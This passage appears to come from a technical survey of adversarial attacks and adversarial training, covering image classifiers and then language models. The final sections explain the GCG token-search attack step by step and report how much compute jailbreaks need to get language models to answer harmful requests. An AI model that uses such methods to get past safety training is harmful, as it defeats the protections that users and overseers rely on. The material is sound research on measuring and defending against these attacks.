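Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with targets and surrogates trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits. When two models' gradients were more closely aligned, the adversarial changes computed on them were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to matching white-box ones. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. Simpler models were usually better surrogates, because a complicated model's loss can have peaks that disappear when the model is trained on different data, and an adversarial example at such a peak is unlikely to transfer.

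The formula doesn't explain why gradients align, and it can fail when the loss surface is curved. It implies that a transferred attack can never beat a white-box one, but some do, probably because a smoother surrogate leads the attacker to a better maximum. Attacks also transferred to random forests, which have no useful gradient to align. One decision tree labelled a digit an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

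### Shared directions

An attacker doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to an error. If the loss is linear and a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of a full gradient step is enough to cause an error, up to $1/\alpha^2$ such directions work. If a fifth of the effect is enough, up to 25 directions work.

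They computed these directions on one MNIST network and tried them on another. They also tested random combinations of the directions.

| Networks | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target | Combinations that fooled the surrogate | Combinations that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

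The more adversarial directions each model has, the more likely the two models are to share some. But the number of directions counted depends on the perturbation size allowed, which was large here. A Euclidean length of 5 is about 0.18 per pixel, nearly six times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a digit can move before each model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit. In one test, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the digit in the adversarial direction, and an adversarially trained target's boundary was on average 0.63 from the surrogate's. An attack of length 5 can therefore easily cross both.

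Some shared directions come directly from the data. Moving 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, by a distance of 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The attacker needs only the two average images for this, not a surrogate model.

However, two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in each digit so that they had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart, but a linear model can't. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small changes still fooled each model, but the attacks did not transfer. The data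 were artificial, but the result shows that models trained on the same images can learn to rely on different features.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful when the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change to every image:

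$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in an image is on average 0.01 above some baseline for one class and 0.01 below it for the other, with independent random variation of 0.25. A single number is almost useless for identifying the class, but the sum of all of them identifies it correctly 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift them all by three times the useful signal and reverse the prediction on almost every image. Ordinary training rewards any network for using the sum, so separately trained networks are likely to share this weakness.

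Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features:

1. They chose a new label for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in a fixed order.
2. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it the new label. On CIFAR-10, the change had a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about two 8-bit levels per number.
3. They trained a new network on the changed images with the new labels.
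4. They tested that network on ordinary images with their true labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next label in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new labels look wrong to a person. In the fixed-order version, a network that learned only from what people can see would label every cat as the next class and score about zero, while guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The network must therefore have reached 43.7% by learning patterns in the tiny changes, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary images.

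The researchers then trained five architectures on the fixed-order data. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the architectures that were more accurate on ordinary images. The sample is small, but we would expect this result if transfer depends on shared features.

### Objections to the experiment

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the random-label version is flawed because the attack can add faint traces of robust features that match the new label. A linear classifier trained on robust features alone reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, well above chance. (Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) In the fixed-order version, the same method scored only 6.8%, so leakage doesn't explain that version's result.

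In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network on unchanged images with entirely wrong labels, and it still learned to classify ordinary test images. Wallace concluded that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, accept much of this but argue that errors can teach a new network only if they reflect useful features. For example, a model that associates green with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn the association from that mistake.

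The most informative objection is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a particular network. It describes examples that fool one network while ten similar networks still give the right answer. With perturbations of up to 8/255, these examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the new examples with fixed-order labels scored 2.5% on ordinary images, while one trained on PGD examples scored 23.7%.

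Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens the evidence linking transfer to useful features. The examples that didn't transfer also taught a new network almost nothing about ordinary images.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is by testing whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four others trained in the same way. Many successful attacks with small budgets exploited weaknesses of a single network, while most with larger budgets changed features that the networks shared. This could help explain why attacks transfer better when the budget is larger. However, the test uses transfer to identify shared features, so this explanation needs other evidence.

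Some of that evidence comes from applying small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original label.

Crawford and colleagues also questioned a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built training images containing mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images had given good robust accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the images still contained fragile features, so removing such features from data is harder than the original result suggested.

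### Overlapping concepts

A newer explanation is that networks become vulnerable when they store too many concepts in too little space. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. A network can represent more concepts than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If concept $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading concept $j$ gives

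$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. With seven directions spaced evenly in two dimensions, neighbours are 51° apart, so adding 1 to one concept adds 0.62 to the reading of each neighbour. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, which limits the interference, but an attacker can choose combinations that make it large.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on small linear networks. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than classes. The input changes that PGD found were very close to those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When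 the layer had one unit per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The same experiments show that transfer should fail when the inputs are independent of one another. In that case, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A correlation pattern across all the classes made the networks arrange their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

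The evidence from image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlaps between classes in the final layer predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the new one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in the final layer may matter more for networks with many classes, such as a ResNet-18 that represents ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions.

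Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude from experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for them to occur. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that their evidence from deep networks is a correlation based on the final layer, which doesn't establish that superposition is the cause.

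### Same function, different representation

Gupta and colleagues explain why changes to an input can transfer between networks when changes to a network's internal values do not. Suppose one network computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input, and a second network uses a rotated version of $\phi(x)$, with $w$ adjusted to compensate. Both give the same answer to every input, so any input that fools one also fools the other. A change to the first network's internal values may not have the same effect in the second, because the second network's representation is rotated.

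An attack that adds a change directly to $\phi(x)$ depends on how the first network arranges its representation. If the second network's arrangement is a random rotation of the first, the same change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 internal dimensions, the change's effect is typically about 4% as large as it was on the first network.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between separately trained models, using ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images worked about as well on the other networks as on the one attacked, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers transferred much less, though those made in the first layer sometimes worked, perhaps because the networks differed little there. The limit on changes was at least 0.25 per value in every attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often small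 changes transfer.

Gupta and colleagues consider image jailbreaks closer to attacks on a model's internals than to attacks on its input. They found some that transferred between models with similar internal representations, as the argument would predict if that classification is right.

Two networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. Real networks can agree on almost every natural image and still differ on slightly changed ones, so their agreement on natural images can't by itself explain why they often agree on the changed ones too.

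### Can all the explanations be partly true?

These explanations are largely compatible. Suppose each network's gradient has a shared part, from the data, and a private part, from its random starting weights and other randomness in training. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, and different networks' private parts are unrelated, the cosine between two networks' gradients is 0.5. An ordinary attack computed on one network then has half its white-box effect on the other. Nakkiran's attack mostly uses the private part, so it hardly transfers.

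Averaging the gradients of four surrogates halves the length of the private part and raises the cosine with the target to 0.63. This may be one reason why using several surrogates often helps. Even infinitely many surrogates would raise the cosine only to 0.71, however. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using up to seven networks.

The relabelling experiment is the best evidence that what the models share includes useful features of real images. It also suggests why attacks transfer poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, since adversarial training discourages the use of fragile features.

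Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. On the superposition account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features its direction overlaps with. More space for features should then make a network more robust, as it did in the toy experiments. But Nakkiran's ResNet-18 had only ten classes to separate, and such a network normally has 512 dimensions in its final layer, yet PGD fooled it on 99.6% of attempts. Lack of space in that layer can't be the whole explanation. Concepts may still overlap in earlier layers, but researchers would have to identify the concepts there to find out.

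## What does adversarial training cost compared with an attack?

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks by attacking it throughout its training. The goal is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the problem an attacker solves, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the defender approximates it with a short run of PGD. The defender therefore has to run an attack on every image in every pass through the training data.

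### Counting one training step

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures the compute for adversarial training in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about 3 forward passes per image. The forward pass counts as one, and the backward pass counts as two because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's inputs. An attack step takes about 2 because it doesn't need gradients for the weights.

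Their training used ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. For each image, this takes:

- 20 forward passes' worth of computation for the ten attack steps
- 1 for the clean output, which the attack tries to move away from
- 2 to evaluate the clean and attacked images for the loss
- 4 for the backward pass through both.

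The total is 27, nine times the total for ordinary training. A simpler version that trains only on the attacked image takes 20 + 3 = 23.

### The computation behind 74% robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation alone could make CIFAR-10 networks robust. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

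$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with a network and dataset of unlimited size, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are. The fit implies that as the computing budget rises, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

The settings for a larger run came from the formula. A network with 94 layers, trained on 500 million images (some of them repeats), reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Training took over $10^{21}$ FLOPs, not counting the computation needed to generate the images. Counted the same way, that is about seven times the computation used to train a 2023 network with 70.69% robust accuracy, three points lower.

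Further progress seems to require much more compute. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate assumes current methods and extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it would have to be too high by a huge factor for scaling alone to be practical.

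### Attacked images that fool people

The 90% plateau is close to human accuracy, according to a small test by the same researchers. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%.

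The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because fewer than two of the four labellers chose the original label and no labeller chose it with high confidence. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network.

The usual budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The agreement between the human figure and the predicted plateau may be partly luck, because only three people took part and the attack targeted the network, not them.

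### Have newer networks done better?

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, though one of their tables gives 74.94%, and 95.76% on clean images. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. During training it processed 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, in 10,000 passes over the equivalent of 50,000 images. With batches of 1,024, that is about 488,000 steps, which took about 43 hours at the reported 3.18 steps per second on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

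One CIFAR-10 network has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but its accuracy fell under a stronger attack. The network uses MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust CIFAR-10 network based on the AutoAttack score. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, also lists the result of the stronger attack, which used BPDA to get past the add-on. The table shows the robust accuracy of three networks with and without the add-on, including one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

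| Original network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case the apparent gain disappeared, which suggests that the add-on mainly masked gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues' network therefore still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. The vision transformer's 74.97% is the highest figure that no published attack is known to have lowered, but the leaderboard did not list that model, and it has had less outside scrutiny.

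Even so, robust accuracy has risen substantially since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues trained a network that scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

### Lost accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks built for the usual attack budget had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, which is 12.01 points below the best ordinary network. Part of that gap comes from the robust networks' older designs. They were 7.59 points behind ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

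The gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet, with half the budget, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use models with similar but not identical designs. When the designs were identical, the gap was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 points on CIFAR-100.

More training data and computation seem to recover much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, and the vision transformer reaches 95.76%. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison has a lower accuracy, 94.78%, but it was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary networks reach 99.50%.

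At the other extreme, researchers designed a network whose robustness they could prove. The proof covers 32.24% of test images, but the network correctly classifies only 44.73% of them when they are unaltered.

### How many attacks does one training run pay for?

Take WideResNet-70-16, the 2023 network with 70.69% robust accuracy. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, one forward pass takes about 77 billion FLOPs. (Wu and colleagues give 38.81 billion, almost exactly half, apparently because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.) An attack step takes two forward passes' worth, so 100 steps on one image take

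$$100 \times 2 \times 77 \times 10^9 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

Training covered 100 million images, at 27 forward passes each:

$$10^8 \times 27 \times 77 \times 10^9 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

The training run therefore took as much computation as 13.5 million attacks.

Network size doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger network increases the computation per pass by the same factor for training and attack. With $D$ training images and $T$ attack steps, training takes $27D/2T$ times as much computation as an attack. For the record network, trained on 500 million images, and a 100-step attack, the ratio is 67.5 million. At the chip speed implied by Bartoldson and colleagues' 3,000-year estimate, a single chip would need about 39 days for the training run and a twentieth of a second for the attack.

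Further scaling would increase the ratio of training compute to attack compute. If training compute grows a millionfold, the best network size and the best number of images each grow about a thousandfold, so an attack step takes only about a thousand times as much compute.

### What the ratio leaves out

The owner trains the network once, while the attacker has to compute a new attack for each image. The record run took as much computation as 13.5 billion forward passes, so if the network eventually classifies 13.5 billion images, training adds the equivalent of one forward pass per image. That could be acceptable for a large online service. But the loss of clean accuracy affects every batch of images for as long as the service uses the network.

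Adversarial training mostly increases the number of images on which the attacker's search fails, although the ratio also gives the impression that it makes the search take more computation. The record network classified 9,368 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, and AutoAttack made it misclassify 1,997 (21%) of those. On an ordinary network, AutoAttack succeeds on almost all correctly classified images.

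Successful attacks on robust networks are usually still quick, as Doldo and colleagues found. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortened the attacks in AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of its four component attacks. Measured robust accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, because the network tended to misclassify vulnerable images early in the attack and extra steps had little effect on the rest.

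Suppose an attacker can use any image and gives up on each one after ten steps. If nearly all the successes come within those ten steps, the attacker needs at most 10 steps per success on an ordinary network and about 47 on the record network. More than $10^{21}$ FLOPs of training have therefore increased the number of steps per success about fivefold.

This calculation understates how well adversarial training protects against an attacker who needs one particular image. AutoAttack fails on the record network in about four cases out of five, and more computation seems to help very little, so such an attacker can't simply use five times as much. No one has proved, however, that the surviving images have no adversarial examples. The value of adversarial training depends heavily on whether the attacker can choose the image.

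### Training with fewer attack steps

The ten attack steps take up most of the compute, so researchers have tried to do without most of them. In "free" adversarial training, the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights also computes the input gradient, with almost no extra computation. Each backward pass is used to update both the weights and the change to the image. The trainer repeats each batch several times so that the change can build up. With eight repeats per batch and an eighth as many passes through the data, the total compute is about the same as for ordinary training.

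Single-step training uses FGSM in place of PGD. It takes the computation of about 5 forward passes per image (2 for the attack and 3 for the weight update) instead of 23, which is less than twice that of ordinary training. But it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a large ImageNet network.

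*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how strongly this depends on the budget. The table gives a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack after training with each of four single-step attacks.

| Training attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.72% | 61.58% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 71.47% | 54.85% | 35.77% |
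| N-FGSM (more noise, no clipping) | 73.14% | 59.81% | 41.65% |
| $\ell^p$-FGSM (a different norm, no noise) | 76.14% | 62.12% | 42.43% |

At 8/255, the network with no robustness had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 84.89%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and resistance to FGSM would have chosen it.

### Inside the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the network was now training on a useless attack. A three-step PGD test was also misleading, because it showed robust accuracy rising to 86%.

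Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because this movement barely affects the loss, minimizing the loss does little to reverse it.

The proposed remedy is to check robustness on held-out images after each pass through the data, and to reset the weights to their average if robustness drops too far. Pan combined this with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. The resets reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to zero, with robust accuracy averaging 50.45%. They don't fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

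*SORA* tries to prevent the collapse by varying the size of the attack's steps. A network trained on steps of one fixed size can learn to resist changes of exactly that size but remain vulnerable to smaller ones. *SORA* compares the slope of the loss before and after each step. If the slope has halved, a quadratic model puts the peak at twice the length of that step. The method uses this estimate, averaged over batches, as the largest allowed step and draws each pixel's step at random below it. The second slope comes from the backward pass that training needs anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. A related measure, the similarity between the two gradients, began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

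Another approach keeps the weak attack and changes the loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the loss on the attacked image with an upper bound that also penalises any large change in the network's scores. The paper reports better robustness for several fast methods without much extra training time. However, the bound applies only to the attacked image found by the single step, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger attacks within the same budget.

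### How much the shortcuts save

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same small network, without synthetic data. Some of the CIFAR-10 results are below.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| Free | 44.34% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
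| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 minutes |

GradAlign prevents sharp curvature by penalising differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, but this takes so much computation that it saves little time. LIET, which removes information about the labels during training, comes within half a point of the best PGD result while taking 37% as long. Averaging the weights made a larger difference than choosing among the better methods. FGSM probably avoided a score of zero because the benchmark keeps the most robust version of each network, which may come from before its robustness collapsed.

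Some fast methods remain unreliable. ELLE averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. NuAT reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90%. A developer who has to repeat failed runs or tune settings for each dataset could lose much of the time saved.

Even the least demanding of these training runs takes far more computation than an attack. Plain FGSM training in this benchmark processes about 5 million images at 5 forward passes each, equivalent to 125,000 attacks of 100 steps. PGD training is equivalent to about 575,000 such attacks. The figure for the record network is over a hundred times higher, mainly because it trained on a hundred times as many images. Those images and a much larger network raised robust accuracy by 23 points. Pan and Yao cite a 2025 study suggesting that part of such gains may not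 be real, because synthetic images can closely resemble the test images.

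## Is the balance of costs different for language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. Gradients are therefore less useful, and a gradient-based attack takes far more computation on text than on an image.

### Searching for tokens

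Suppose a spam filter runs on a language model, and an attacker with the model's weights can add ten tokens to the end of a spam email. The email is still spam, so the attack succeeds if the filter lets it through. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible endings. For any one ending, there are about 500,000 ways to change a single token.

As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, computing the exact effect of every swap would take a forward pass for each one, but a gradient can estimate them all from one backward pass. The model represents each token $v$ by an embedding $e_v$, a list of numbers. The loss changes smoothly with these numbers, although the attacker can only choose embeddings that belong to real tokens. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $t$, replacing $v$ with $v'$ there should change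 the loss by about

$$(e_{v'} - e_v) \cdot g_t.$$

*HotFlip* (2017) used this kind of estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time.

The estimate can be badly wrong, because two embeddings may be far apart and the slope at one says little about the loss at the other. Attackers therefore use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary ending and repeats four steps:

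1. Run one forward and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every swap.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising swaps at each of the ten positions.
3. Choose 128 swaps from the shortlist at random and run a forward pass on each resulting email.
4. Keep the best of the 128 and start again.

### The computation for one attack

The gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, which brings one round of GCG to 131. Bartoldson and colleagues count two forward passes for each step of an image attack. A 128-round GCG attack therefore needs nearly 17,000 forward passes, while a 100-step image attack needs 200.

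This is still tiny compared with pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) uses the standard estimates of $2N$ FLOPs per token for a forward pass and $6N$ for training, where $N$ is the number of weights. On a 200-token email, 128 rounds take about 6.7 million × $N$ FLOPs. Pretraining on 300 billion tokens, as for the Pythia family of research models, takes 1.8 trillion × $N$. The attack takes about 1/270,000 of the pretraining compute, whatever the model's size.

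Attackers may also have methods that need less computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues argue in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that tests of language models should report the attacker's computation, much as cryptographers report a work factor. They measured the average computation an attack used per request before it had succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. For GCG, this was 400 trillion FLOPs on a model with 7 billion weights, 20 times as much as on a model with 0.5 billion. Most of the increase comes from the forward passes, each of which takes 14 times as much computation on the larger model.

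On the same 7-billion-weight model, an attack that put each request into randomly chosen standard disguises needed only 23 trillion FLOPs. It succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 73% for GCG. The FLOP totals are doubtful because the formula behind them includes a judge model that should take about 30 trillion FLOPs to read a single answer. But the success rates don't depend on those totals, and they suggest that making the gradient search require more compute would not have protected this model.

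### Larger models and longer attacks

Howe and colleagues tested how robustness changes as models grow and as attackers and defenders use more computation. Their models came from the Pythia family and the more capable Qwen2.5 family, and had between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. They turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and training on 20,000 examples of a task.

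There were six classification tasks:

- detecting spam
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB)
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch)
- deciding which of two words is longer (WordLength).

The seventh task, refusing harmful requests, was generative. The researchers ran all six classification tasks on Pythia, and they ran four of those and the generative task on Qwen2.5.

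The researchers used three attacks, GCG, RandomToken and BEAST, each of which adds tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time, and 1,280 such guesses take about as much computation as ten rounds of GCG. BEAST builds a 25-token ending one token at a time without gradients, keeping the best seven of 49 candidates at each step. In the password and word-length tasks, the model is told to ignore anything added, so the correct answer can't change. For the other tasks, they checked a random sample by hand.

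Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, ten rounds of the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a word-length task, size made no clear difference. Larger models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had received safety training.

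The effect of the attacker's computation was much more regular. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation used, the trend lines have the form

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^a,$$

where $c$ and $a$ depend on the model and the attack. With $a = 1$, doubling the computation would double the odds of success, raising a 1% success rate to about 2% and a 50% success rate to 67%. The curves showed no threshold below which attacks were useless or above which they suddenly worked. A cipher's user relies on such a threshold being far out of reach.

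### When both sides double their computation

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved in most cases, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

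A small amount of adversarial training made the Pythia spam filters harder to attack. Before the training, an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After training with ten times that much compute (0.001%), the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The researchers plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, using logarithmic axes. A slope of $s$ on this plot means that the computation the attacker needs grows as the defender's computation to the power $s$. The slope was below 1 for every model size.

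Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a 2% success rate takes $10^{12}$ FLOPs against a model whose owner used $10^{15}$ for adversarial training. If the owner doubles that to $2 \times 10^{15}$, the attacker needs $2^{0.5} = 1.41$ times as much compute to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles has $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, 41% more than necessary, so the success rate rises above 2%. The owner has to use a hundred times as much compute to make the attacker need ten times as much.

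However, the curves for larger models lay further up and to the left, meaning the attacker needed more computation relative to the defender. Howe and colleagues conclude that, if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

That conclusion applies to attacks similar to those used in training. Training against GCG also protected the models from BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker placed the attack tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved only slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size, although this version of the attack takes more computation.

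### How the defender's computation grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) uses Howe and colleagues' published data to measure the effect of size more directly. It covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the method and the rule for interpreting the results before examining the outcomes.

Canale counts all the computation used for adversarial training, including the search for adversarial examples, until 128 rounds of GCG succeed at most 10% of the time. This must still be true at the next checkpoint, and accuracy on ordinary text must be within two percentage points of its starting value. The study then fits a curve in which the total computation grows as $N^\alpha$. The intervals in the last column of the table are wider to allow for the study's eight separate analyses.

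| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | 95% interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (main analysis) | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
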